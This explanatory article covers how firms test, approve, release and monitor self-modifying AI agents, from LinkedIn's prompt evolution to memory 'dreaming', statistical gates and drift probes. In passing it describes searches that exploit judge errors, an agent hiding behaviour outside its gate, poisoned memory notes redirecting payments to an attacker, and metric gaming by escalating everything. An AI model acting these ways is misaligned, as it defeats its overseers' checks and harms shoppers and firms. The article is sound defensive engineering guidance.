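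*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline loop in regular use. The agent works in more than 36 languages, answering product questions, handling cancellations and routing other requests to staff. It ran on GPT-4o-mini when the paper was written.

The running agent keeps the short-term context a conversation needs but carries no hidden state from one session to the next. It gets lasting knowledge only from versioned artifacts, such as prompts and retrieval configurations, that have passed an evaluation. LinkedIn chose not to fine-tune the model because the company's support information changes too quickly.

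Writing prompts by hand could take weeks for a single line of business. LinkedIn replaced this with an evolutionary search, which works as follows:

1. A language model writes N different prompts from the company's business rules.
2. The system runs each prompt on a set of test cases, D, and calculates its fitness, f(p) = S(p, D). It saves the scores so that it doesn't have to test a surviving prompt again.
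3. It keeps the K prompts with the highest fitness.
4. It picks two of these, blends them into a new prompt and alters the result slightly. It repeats this until it has N prompts again.
5. It goes through steps 2 to 4 for a set number of generations. After scoring the last set, it returns the best prompt as the candidate.

The base model and the snapshot of support content stay fixed throughout, so prompts compete on equal terms.

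The business rules stay fixed too. For the refund agent, these would include the $100 limit. Before selection, the system either removes any prompt that breaks a rule or sets that prompt's fitness to zero. If compliance were just one part of the score, higher accuracy could offset a broken rule. This protection depends on detecting violations, and a prompt whose text follows the rules can still lead the model to break one in conversation.

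Wang and colleagues tested the search on 30 cases in which the agent had to choose between searching the help articles and passing the user to a consultant. The best initial prompt got 20 cases right (66.7%). After one generation the best prompt got 22 right (73.3%), and a second generation didn't improve on that. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval around 22 out of 30 runs from about 56% to 86%, and picking the highest scorer from many prompts on the same cases biases its score upward. Versions of the search without blending or without alterations stayed at 20 correct cases. The researchers conclude that both operations are necessary, but a difference of two cases can't establish that.

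#### The evaluators

The search can only be as good as its scores. LinkedIn combines fixed rules with language-model judges. The judges rate separate qualities, such as whether an answer is based on retrieved content and whether the agent understood the request. People periodically label samples to calibrate the results. In the offline tests, GPT-4.1 judged answers written by a different model.

On 100 support chats, the full set of ratings agreed with human labels 87% of the time. Agreement fell to 76% without the rating for groundedness (whether the retrieved content supports the response), and to 67% when the judge gave only one overall score. This is a good argument for separate ratings. But the full set still disagreed with human labels 13% of the time, and a search that tries many prompts may find one that exploits the judge's mistakes.

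The whole cycle typically runs once a week, but new content or a detected fall in quality can start it early. It takes a few hours to a few days. A candidate must then pass offline checks and a staged release before it reaches all users. LinkedIn also keeps a pool of content it knows to be safe. When bad data got into a search index that took hours to rebuild, LinkedIn redirected questions to that pool and restored service in minutes.

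#### What the live test measured

LinkedIn randomly assigned users to this system or to its original agent, which had a handwritten prompt, fixed retrieval and periodic human checks. It planned a four-week test but stopped after two weeks, when the effects were stable and remained significant after a correction for stopping early.

| Measure | Original agent | New system | Difference in points (95% interval) |
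|---|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved without staff | 33.7% | 42.7% | +9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) |
| Cancellations completed without staff | 61.9% | 66.6% | +4.8 (3.8 to 5.7) |
| Requests routed to the right queue | 38.2% | 68.8% | +30.6 (23.6 to 37.6) |

The first two rows cover about 89,000 and 41,000 conversations. The routing figure comes from 356 labelled decisions for each system, so its interval is much wider, but even the low end of that interval is a large gain. A question can be resolved without staff and still be answered incorrectly. LinkedIn also monitored satisfaction scores, user ratings and escalations, and none got worse.

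The new system introduced evolved prompts, agent-controlled retrieval, and repeated improvement guided by the evaluators all at once, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The test also lasted only two weeks, about two rounds of a weekly cycle, at one company that was testing its own product.

Neither group used an agent that could freely write lasting memories at runtime, so the test can't show that keeping memory separate from behavioural changes caused the gain, or that such an agent would have done worse. It does show that a large support service can improve substantially without letting its agent carry lessons from session to session.

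### Consolidating memory between sessions

Some systems run a scheduled job that reviews an agent's memory and past sessions while the agent isn't working. Anthropic's version, called "dreaming", is still a research preview. Its documentation, *Dreams*, describes a job that reads one memory store and up to 100 session transcripts, then merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new insights.

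The job copies the original store and writes its changes to the copy, which has no effect on the agent until a developer attaches it to future sessions. The documentation doesn't describe any required review. A developer can read the new store and discard it, or write a script that attaches it as soon as the job finishes. Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), likewise describes a choice between automatic updates and review.

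A firm that wants a gate has to build it, for example by letting only its release process attach new stores. It should also check whether the dream finished successfully, because a failed or cancelled one leaves a partly written store. A dream can take hours, and notes that an instance adds to the old store after it is copied would probably be missing from the new one.

A dream's scope matters as much as who approves it. A dream that covers one shop mostly tidies facts that can change at runtime. One that covers all 200 shops creates shared memory, as a nightly merge of their notes would, so its output is a candidate. Anthropic promotes learning across agents, and its announcement lists recurring mistakes and shared team preferences among the patterns dreaming can find.

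Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents dreaming as a way to organise memory and correct mistakes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that research, describes a test in the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had wrongly noted that a building stood on the far side of a mountain, so it believed it had already crossed. While using that note, it fell from the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. Dreaming corrected the note by comparing it with the session log, and Claude then reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single case from a game, and the log contained the right answer.

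Preferring the latest value is risky for permissions, because a shopper's claim that the owner has dropped a rule would be newer than the rule. The optional instructions for a dream also need care. The documentation's example is an instruction to ignore one-off debugging notes, but much of the benefit in IBM's tests came from lessons that appeared only once.

*State & Memory Management* gives inconsistent advice on reviewing the results. It recommends that people review extracted rules before these become shared policy, but elsewhere it recommends scheduled consolidation that automatically turns recurring patterns into procedures. Jayaram and colleagues are more cautious after their experience with the popular but wrong guideline. Their software can't detect when a guideline is stale or harmful, and they wouldn't run a memory loop unattended without some signal of correctness or recency.

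## Testing and approving a proposed change

A lesson that appears in hundreds of run records can still be wrong, as IBM's engineers found with their popular guideline about reading long lists. The proposed change to the refund agent is one new line: "Open the courier's report before paying a damage claim." The line should pass a four-part check before the firm gives it to 200 shops.

| Part of the gate | What it checks | Example for the courier line |
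|---|---|---|
| Target cases | The change fixes the failure that prompted it | The agent opens the report in claims where it used to skip it |
| Protected cases | The agent still does well what it did well before | It still refunds a parcel that never arrived |
| Safety tests | The agent still keeps its limits | It passes a $150 request to the staff |
| Named approver | A particular person accepts responsibility | The head of payments reads the results and signs |

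*FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system that answers questions about company filings, applies the first two parts strictly. A new skill must help with the kind of question that prompted it, and every protected answer that was correct must stay correct. It also runs negative controls, questions outside the skill's scope that must never activate the skill. For the courier line, a negative control could be a shopper returning a jumper in the wrong size, since that return needs no damage report.

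Safety tests need their own pass mark, so that better answers elsewhere can't offset a broken refund limit. Chen's results suggest that these tests should cover the firm's own rules as well as general norms. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of factual, policy, privacy and bias tests, which the firm would rerun after any change to the model, prompt templates or retrieval ranking, and after major changes to the documents.

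Reviewing only the text of a change takes less compute than testing it. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a language model compares the old and new text of a skill and scores whether the edit has deleted or weakened anything useful. This could catch a missing refund limit, but it probably wouldn't have caught IBM's bad guideline, which sounded sensible.

### Why the average score is not enough

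Many self-improving agents keep any edit that raises their average score on a set of test cases. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on five benchmarks with four models. Accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases that the agent had already solved, depending on the benchmark and model.

Their alternative runs the old and new versions on the same cases. It counts the wins, *w* (cases that only the new version solves), and the losses, *l* (cases that only the old version solves). If the edit made no real difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to be a win or a loss. The chance of at least *w* wins would then be

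p = Pr[ Binomial(w + l, ½) ≥ w ]

If a proposed change wins on five cases and loses on three, the average rises, but p is 0.36, so luck could easily explain the result. With eight wins and no losses, p is 0.004. These values assume that under the null hypothesis a win has probability ½. A firm that considers a loss λ times as bad as a win is good replaces ½ with λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 2, eight wins and no losses give p = 0.04, which still passes at the usual 5% level. The approval gate also caps the share of previously solved cases that a change may break.

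This gate reduced the share of broken cases in 19 of the 20 combinations and matched the old rule in the other. Final scores were higher in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. The case-by-case comparison without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points. The method requires a clear pass or fail for each case, which many customer conversations don't provide.

*GRASP* (2026) draws up to half of its test cases from tasks the agent previously failed and up to half from tasks it passed. It sets a fixed limit on how many of the passed tasks may now fail. If the best candidate change causes any of them to fail, a model tries to narrow the change. For example, the courier line might then apply only to claims above $20.

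A pass rate can also stay the same while the agent starts doing something new. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) aligns runs with and without a skill and flags differences, such as a write to a place the agent never touched without it. For the refund agent, this comparison might show that the new version leaves comments on orders, where another instance could read them.

### Testing with full and empty memories

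Tests with an empty memory show what the release does on its own, and engineers can repeat them exactly. But the shops will run the release with a month or more of notes in memory. Shao and colleagues' feedback cases showed how misleading tests with an empty memory can be, and *MemEvoBench* likewise reports significantly higher safety scores when agents did its tasks without memory.

*Remembering More, Risking More* tested whether an agent's stored memory causes safety violations. The study built simulated offices, froze a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions, and ran the same 40 requests against each copy. The copies were read-only, so the tests added nothing to memory. The same model also answered each request without memory. The study attributed a violation to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content could be traced to a stored entry.

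The rate of such violations generally rose as memory grew. In the simulated offices, it reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old notes, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favours recent notes. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce because the researchers chose requests that had caused problems in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates with the same upward trend.

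Keeping the requests fixed was important. When the researchers ran an agent on real Enron emails from the period before the energy company collapsed, violations accumulated even without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive.

For the refund agent, the firm needs to test the current release and the candidate with both kinds of memory. Invented results for how often the agent skips the courier's report might be:

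| | Empty memory | Memories copied from shops |
|---|---|---|
| Current release | 20% | 30% |
| Candidate | 2% | 15% |

With an empty memory, the new line nearly solves the problem. With real memories, the agent still skips the report in 15% of claims, perhaps because notes about grateful shoppers make it more likely to pay quickly. If the firm had tested only with an empty memory, it would have approved the line and got worse results than it expected.

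The firm can't test the proposed change on all 200 memories, but it could test it on copies of 20, including the oldest and largest. If the change affects how the agent writes its memory, existing copies won't be suitable because the old rules produced them. The firm would have to run old sessions through the new rules to build memories for the test.

### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built and tested an automatic gate for rules that an agent writes for itself. The agent proposes the rules, and a runtime program outside its control decides which of them persist. The model's weights stay fixed. The process has four steps:

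1. **Detect.** After each turn, an evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. The runtime flags a run if a score falls more than 0.15 below its peak, or if the peak is still below 0.5 after ten steps without a meaningful gain.
2. **Notice.** The runtime posts a notice in a workspace that the agent can read. If a closer check of the latest step also finds a failure, such as a wrong tool call, it saves the session as a test case.
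3. **Heal.** The agent reads the notice, inspects the failure and writes a candidate rule.
4. **Validate.** The runtime tests the rule, then promotes or retires it.

#### The admission test

The runtime replays up to three sessions that contained the failure and up to two protected ones, this time with the candidate in force. Let Δ(i, j) be the new score of session *i* on metric *j* minus its original score. The rule persists only if

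Δ(i, target) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure case

Δ(i, j) > −0.05 for every replayed case and every metric

A proposed rule fails if it loses 0.05 or more on any metric, however much it helps elsewhere. For example, a rule to check the file path before deleting anything would fail if it lowered a protected session's score by 0.06, even if it raised the target score by 0.30.

When replay isn't possible, the runtime uses a forward trial. It monitors the next three sessions and promotes the rule if the original failure stops or its rate falls by at least 5 percentage points. The trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. If no earlier failure rate is available, the runtime sets it to 100%. A rule can then pass even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions, because that counts as a drop from 100% to 67%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay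 was unavailable, the runtime promoted all 70 proposed rules.

The runtime also replays every saved case with all the active rules together, and fails the rule set if any case's score drops by 0.05 or more on any metric.

#### What the experiment found

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four groups of tasks, each with and without the harness, which gave 16 matched pairs. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the runtime promoted 1,244 of them. Of the rejections, 383 were based on replay. In 211 of these, or 55%, the rule had improved its target case but harmed a protected one. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

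But some of those 211 may be false alarms. The runtime compares each replay's score with the score from the original session, and agents vary from run to run. Protected cases were chosen because they went well, so a second attempt will tend to score a little lower even without a new rule. Failure cases will tend to score higher for the same reason. The test also makes many comparisons, 20 for five sessions and four metrics. If each had an independent 5% chance of a random drop, the test would reject a harmless rule 64% of the time.

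*ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding which step caused a failure, deals with this by running a placebo. It replays the agent's original action through the same machinery, lets the agent continue afresh, and compares the changed run with this placebo run. The harness could likewise replay each case both with and without the candidate.

The average task-completion score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the 95% intervals for the gain excluded zero. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 (interval 0.006 to 0.040). On retail customer service with Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 0.669 to 0.701 (interval 0.003 to 0.061). Gains in all 16 pairs would be unlikely if the harness had no effect, although the pairs aren't independent because they share tasks and models.

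The gains also can't be credited to the gate, because the study compared an agent with the whole harness to one that wrote no rules at all. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the same agent with its rules admitted immediately.

Rules that pass testing individually can still do harm in combination. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness started 0.017 ahead of the plain agent and ended 0.016 behind it, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The whole-corpus check couldn't detect this decline because it replays only saved failures and looks for drops of at least 0.05 in single cases, so it misses small declines spread over many tasks.

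#### How far it resembles an offline gate

The harness puts a candidate rule into effect provisionally, so the agent acts on it while the runtime is testing it. This does little harm in a benchmark, but in a forward trial of a bad rule, the refund agent would pay out real money for three sessions before anyone judged the rule. With a strictly offline gate, the agent doesn't use a candidate rule with shoppers until it has passed.

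Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent cooperates. The agent has no tool for editing the evaluator, the gate or the saved cases, but the design doesn't defend against an agent that stores its behaviour somewhere else. The two protected cases in each round are not chosen for relevance to the rule, so both could be about address corrections when the change concerns refunds.

The loop cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. With an offline gate, the tests would still cost money, but shoppers wouldn't have to wait for them.

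### How many cases the firm needs

Five replayed sessions can't show that a failure is rare. Suppose the candidate makes no wrong payment in 300 independent tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the changed agent makes no errors in 300 independent tests, the firm can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without an error. If the 200 shops receive 4,000 refund requests a day, a 1% error rate would still mean 40 wrong decisions daily. Running 30 requests ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent tests, because the firm would learn little about requests it left out.

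Comparing two versions takes more cases. If the current release makes errors at rate p₁ and the firm wants to detect a rise to p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first number sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 2% to 4%:

n = 6.18 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 900

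| Error rate rises from 2% to | Cases for each version |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 3,000 |
| 4% | about 900 |
| 6% | about 290 |
| 8% | about 160 |

With 100 cases for each version, the firm would detect an increase from 2% to 4% only about one time in five, so a result of "no significant loss" is weak evidence that nothing got worse.

Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of runs needed to detect a change in the error rate. If the candidate breaks 3% of cases and fixes 1%, raising the error rate from 2% to 4%, about 620 shared cases are enough. That is 1,240 runs, compared with 1,800 when the versions are tested on separate cases. More cases are needed when many come from the same shop, because they resemble one another. 900 cases from three shops therefore contain less information than 900 from a hundred shops.

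Few firms will have 900 good test cases for every possible failure, so they can use most of the cases they have to test for errors that cost money. Limits that the refund tool enforces in its own code need only ordinary software tests, which are far cheaper.

### Small losses that add up

A gate usually allows some loss, because no test can prove that a change causes none. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of protected cases correctly, and each release may lose up to one percentage point compared with the release before it. Ten releases could each pass and leave the agent at 85%. If every release is instead compared with the original 95%, none can pass below 94%.

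Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates it for software that classifies patients. The approval rule allowed an update to lose up to 5 points on one measure if it improved another. The proposed updates alternated between losing 2.5 points of sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) while gaining 1.25 points of specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and the reverse. After two updates, both measures were down 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version let both decline significantly.

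If updates are compared only with the first version, the software can lose everything it has gained since the start. For this reason, the policy with the fixed reference did worst in a second simulation, where updates improved the software for a while and then alternated between making it worse and making it better. If the refund agent improves to 98%, a reference of 95% would allow it to fall back to 94%.

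Feng and colleagues' stricter policies test an update against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. These policies controlled the decline in the first simulation and avoided the large swings in the second. A simpler rule for the refund agent would be to compare each candidate with the original release and the best one since. To do this, the firm has to keep the old releases runnable, or at least keep their results on a frozen set of cases.

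The one-point allowance is hard to check. At 95% accuracy, it takes about 5,900 cases for each version to show, with the same confidence and power, that a candidate has lost less than one point.

### Replaying old records

The firm can use run records as ready-made test cases for the first step of a task, giving the candidate release the same request and seeing what it does next. After that, a record is useful only while the candidate does what the old release did.

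A plain replay fails in the cases that matter most for this change. In the 300 runs that prompted the courier line, the agent never opened the courier's report, so the log has no report to return when the candidate tries to open it.

An experiment with web agents shows how quickly two runs can diverge after one action changes. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the agent's chosen first action from its options and let it carry on. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs, and the two pages it had reached shared about half their words.

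*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) explains that logged outcomes can be used to judge a new policy only where the old policy sometimes took the same actions. If the old release never asked shoppers for a photo, reweighting its logs can't show how shoppers would react to the request. Telling the agent about a check can also change what it does. In *agent-risk* (2026), a prompt that announced a gate made the agent abandon more tasks than replay from earlier logs had predicted.

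Old records also depend on which cases the agent was given. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a set of traces may be artificially easy because the previous policy sent the hard work elsewhere. Staff took the awkward refund cases, so the refund agent's logs may have few of them. A new release can also change future requests, since more people will ask for refunds if word spreads that a shop pays quickly.

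It is better to restore the starting point and run the candidate live in a copy of the environment. *ReplayRCA* does this for a simulated environment that always responds the same way. It repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step, checks that every response exactly matches the recorded one, and only then changes the action at that step.

Real environments are harder to rebuild. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) reconstructed users' files and software from 129 real sessions with coding agents. To check a reconstruction, they reran the original tool calls and scored how closely the results matched the record. The average score was 0.92 out of 1, and 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces were accepted. For the refund agent, the firm would need test versions of the order system, the payment system and the courier's records, plus a simulated shopper. The simulated shopper is probably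 the weakest part, because real shoppers may argue in ways that nobody thought to include.

Recorded histories can be enough for testing when they already contain every option being tested. Business Standard describes Dream-RSI, a Google system that tests strategies for exploring possible solutions against records of past explorations. Google reported that it needed up to 162 times fewer agent calls than one existing system. This makes it much cheaper to choose between recorded paths, but if a refund conversation takes a new turn, there is no record of what happens next.

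### When the tests themselves mislead

A test set becomes less reliable the more it is used. Suppose an automated search produces 20 candidates, each exactly as good as the current release, which gets 90% of cases right. On a test of 100 cases, luck moves each score by about 3 points either way. If luck affects each score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 95.6% on average, and the firm would see an apparent improvement of more than five points even though no candidate is better than the current release.

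SAGE's significance test reduces the chance of a false success in a single comparison. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they reuse the same validation cases at every step, so that chance grows over a long series of edits. The firm can keep three sets of cases: one for developing candidates, one for the gate, and a sealed one that it runs only on the final candidate. Reporting only pass or fail from the sealed set makes it harder to tailor a change to particular cases. New cases should replace those that people have seen too often, but the frozen reference set has to stay the same.

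Model judges add their own errors. In an early version of the Self-Healing Harness, the judges marked the agent down for using the harness's read-only tools. This complaint appeared in 14% of the explanations that Tayebati and colleagues sampled, and new instructions to the judges cut it to 0.17%. After several rounds of corrections, Shi and colleagues' judges agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but only on some of the 11 qualities they scored.

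Judge errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge misses 10% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. With a true error rate of 2%, it reports

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

When the true error rate is 4%, the judge flags 8.4% of cases. The measured difference between the two versions has shrunk from 2 points to 1.7, and the false flags add noise, so the firm now needs about 3,000 cases for each version instead of 900. For payments, the firm should read the result from the tool log, where a fixed rule can check the amount and the date. It can keep the judges for questions such as whether a reply was polite, and compare a sample of their verdicts with people's.

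### The person who approves

Passing the tests shows that the candidate did well on the cases the firm thought to include, so the approver has to ask which cases the firm left out. For the courier line, a missing case might be a courier whose reports take five days, or a shop that delivers its own parcels and has no reports.

Approval can easily become a formality. In the harness experiment, the runtime promoted 1,244 rules in 16 runs, far more than a person could examine carefully. An approver who sees a passing score beside every candidate will also learn that signing is usually safe. If someone signed all 50 of last year's candidates, the record alone won't show whether the changes were good or nobody read them.

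Approval is more likely to be a real decision if the approver didn't write the candidate and has the authority to refuse it without having to prove that it is harmful. The report should also begin with the protected cases that got worse, because people may stop reading if they see an average first. It should give the number of cases behind each result and list what nobody tested. Small changes help too, since an approver can understand one new line in a minute.

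The firm can also test its approvers by occasionally submitting a proposed change with a known flaw, such as a reworded instruction that drops the 30-day limit. If an approver signs three of five such changes, their approval adds little protection, and the firm should reduce the number of changes or give the approver more time. Someone must withdraw the flawed changes before release, whether or not the approver signs them.

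## Releasing, watching and rolling back a change

When the head of payments signs, the courier line becomes part of release 13. All 200 shops are then still running release 12, some instances are halfway through a claim, and every shop has a memory that its agent wrote under the old release.

### What a release has to name

An agent's model, instructions, tools, skills and memory format belong in one release because each depends on particular versions of the others. *The Rollback That Couldn't*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, sketches a case in which an agent starts inventing refund amounts after a prompt change. The team restores last week's prompt, which nobody has tested with the current tools and stored memory, and the agent gets worse. The old prompt refers to a tool that another team has since renamed, and the memory store is full of summaries in the newer prompt's format, which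 the old prompt treats as user instructions.

Some mismatches don't show in the files. For example, a tool can keep its name and parameters while the service behind it switches from approximate to exact matching, so the release should also record the version of that service.

Changing an agent's model can require new instructions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent at Nubank, a financial company. On GPT-4.1, the agent looked up the customer's data before replying, although nobody had told it to. On GPT-5, it stopped doing this and resumed only after the team added an explicit instruction.

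The contents of memory can't be part of a release, since they differ in every shop, but the format of an entry can.

### Letting long tasks finish where they began

*Updating AI Agents safely in production* (Van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when a release changes in the middle of a task. A fraud-detection agent calls a tool that gives a transaction a highly suspicious score of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Before the agent acts on the score, engineers deploy a version of the tool that uses a scale from 0 to 100. The agent now reads its history alongside the new tool description and takes the score as 8 out of 100. It lets the transaction through without any crash, and the decision looks plausible.

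Their remedy is pinning, in which every task finishes on the release it started with and new tasks start on the latest one. (Their company, Restate, makes software that does this.) Pinning also prevents a person's approval under one policy from being counted as approval under another. The old release has to stay available, unchanged, until its last task ends. That can take weeks if a task is waiting for someone's approval, and the old release may need security patches in the meantime.

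Tasks pinned to the old release also keep its faults. If skipped courier checks are costing a lot of money, the firm may want to move open claims to release 13. Van Dongen and Guardiani allow such moves as deliberate, recorded exceptions. The firm can avoid the misread history by restarting a claim from the shopper's original request, provided someone first checks what the agent has already paid.

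Even with pinning, a shop's old claims on release 12 and its new claims on release 13 will read the same memory store for a while. Release 13 therefore has to write entries that release 12 can read correctly, or the memory service has to hide release 13's entries from the claims still on release 12.

### Starting with a few shops

The firm shouldn't give release 13 to every shop at once. Nubank launched each variant of its card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic and increased the share later. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, guidance for users of Amazon's cloud service, suggests starting at 5–10%.

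For the refund agent, a 5% rollout should cover ten whole shops. If the firm sent 5% of every shop's requests to release 13, the new release would write to all 200 shops' memories from the first day, and a rollback would have to clean all of them. The ten shops should include some with old, large memories, and the firm should snapshot each memory before the switch.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out further conditions, though it tests its statistics in simulation, not on a working agent. The firm fixes the stop condition before the trial and names someone with the authority to end it. The candidate may not change itself during the trial, because it would no longer be the version that passed the gate. An agent whose actions have consequences may need to start in shadow mode. Release 13 would then record a decision on each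 refund without carrying it out, while release 12 continued to handle the refunds.

Suppose the ten shops receive 200 refund requests a day and staff check every decision. The current release gets 2% wrong, or about four a day. The firm decides to stop the trial on any day with ten or more wrong decisions. If release 13 is no worse than release 12, the chance of a stop on a given day is about 0.8%. If its error rate is 6%, the chance is about 77%, so a bad release would probably last only a day or two. These figures assume that errors are independent, which they may not be when one shop's memory causes several of them.

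Even this rule gives false alarms if the firm applies it often enough. Over 14 days, it would trigger a stop about 10% of the time even if the error rate hadn't changed. Running an ordinary 5% significance test every morning and stopping at the first positive result would give more false alarms.

The firm also has to watch measures that can trade off against each other. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support agent can raise customer satisfaction by passing difficult cases to people. Release 13 could cut wrong refunds to zero by sending every claim to the shop's staff, so the stop condition should also cover the share of requests sent to staff.

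### Detecting drift between releases

After all 200 shops have moved to release 13, their notes keep accumulating. The easiest check looks for changes in the configuration, not in behaviour. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends taking regular snapshots of each environment's settings, comparing them with the approved baseline and raising an alert for any difference that no approved change explains. This would catch a guardrail that an engineer turned off during an incident and forgot to turn back on.

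To catch a change that came from memory, a firm can watch the agent's live behaviour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests monitoring the mix of tool calls so that unusual shifts trigger a new evaluation. But an agent that handles refunds will pay more of them in January than in June because shoppers return Christmas presents. To separate a change in the agent from a change in its work, the firm needs a probe set, a fixed group of test tasks that it gives the agent repeatedly.

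#### What counts as drift

Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, a workshop paper, defines interference as the expected divergence between an agent's policies before and after a memory update. Applied to a probe set, this gives a measure of drift:

drift = average over probes *q* of D( π( · | q, M ), π( · | q, M′ ) )

M is the memory before the update and M′ the memory after it. A simple choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action. The note about quick refunds, for example, cut the agent's chance of passing the 34-day-old order to staff from 95% to 60%. If the agent otherwise pays, then

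D = ½ × ( |0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40| ) = 0.35

The average can hide a change like this. If the other 39 probes in a set of 40 are unaffected, the drift is only 0.35 / 40 ≈ 0.009. The firm should also report the largest change on any single probe.

A large divergence can be correct, since the note about replies in French should change nearly every reply. So the firm has to measure divergence on the actions that memory isn't allowed to change, such as the decision to pay.

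Inhar also argues that, under certain conditions, how likely the agent is to retrieve the updated part of memory determines how much interference to expect. A probe can't reveal a note's effect unless it causes the agent to retrieve that note. Even in July, the refund agent's probe set needs questions about Christmas returns, or a bad note on that subject will go unnoticed until December.

#### Running the probes

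The firm copies each live instance, including its memory, and connects the copy to test versions of the order and payment systems. It runs every probe several times with memory on and with memory off, then compares both sets of results with those the release produced when it was approved.

| Memory off | Memory on | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Same as approved | Same as approved | No drift on these probes |
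| Same as approved | Different | The shop's memory |
| Different | Different | The model, a tool or a setting |
| Different | Same as approved | The same places; memory may be masking the change |

With memory off, all instances on one release should behave alike. If the configuration check finds no differences, the firm can use one set of memory-off runs for the whole fleet, and only the memory-on runs need 200 copies. The firm can then repeat the memory-off probes many times to make the baseline more precise.

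The comparison should cover the details of each tool call. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records separately whether the agent chose a different tool, gave it different arguments, or changed the order or target of its calls. A refund agent that still opens the payment tool but enters $90 instead of $60 would look normal in a count of tool calls. Dabas and colleagues varied the share of biased memories in the agent's input and found that a small fraction could produce nearly as much tool drift as a full set.

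Agents also vary from run to run. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) raises this as a problem for any comparison between versions. If two identical agents each make a wrong payment in 5% of runs and the firm runs each 20 times, their measured error rates will differ by about five percentage points on average.

The firm can find the note responsible by removing notes one at a time. Pan and colleagues restore the agent's state just before an action and continue it twice, once with the original memory and once with a single note rewritten to remove its suspect content. They repeat this and take a majority vote. In their airline-booking example, one note looks suspicious but is harmless, while a routine-looking note causes the agent to send the payment to an attacker. Rewriting the second note is the only change that fixes the booking.

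Testing five retrieved notes one at a time takes five extra replays, so Pan and colleagues run the replays offline and train a small model on the results to give quick warnings during live work. Testing notes one at a time can also miss the combined effect of similar notes. If the refund agent has 50 notes about shoppers who liked quick refunds, removing any one of them may not change what the agent does.

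#### Comparing shops with one another

If one shop's agent pays late claims far more often than the other 199, its own memory is the likely cause. If 60 agents change in the same direction, they may have learned the same lesson independently, or their probes may share a faulty test tool. If all 200 change together, comparing them with one another won't reveal the change, so the firm still needs the approved release as a fixed reference. Tallam likewise recommends keeping a baseline profile of behaviour and raising an alert when the total deviation grows too large.

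If the firm runs a 5% significance test on each of 200 unchanged instances, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a round. An engineer who investigates ten healthy shops every week will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

One correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each shop's test uses a threshold of 0.025%. The expected number of false alarms falls to 0.05 a round, or one every 20 rounds. This makes each test less sensitive, so each shop needs about three times as many probe runs for the same chance of detecting real drift.

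Repeating the test takes less work. The firm reruns the probes only on the shops that raised an alarm, using fresh runs, and investigates those that fail again. About ten healthy shops go to the second test and on average 0.5 of them fail it, so the firm has about one false alarm every two rounds. The firm will also miss some real drift, because if each test detects a drifting shop 90% of the time, both detect it 81% of the time. If chance error in the memory-off baseline caused the first alarms, the firm has to rerun the baseline too, or the same error will cause false alarms in the second test.

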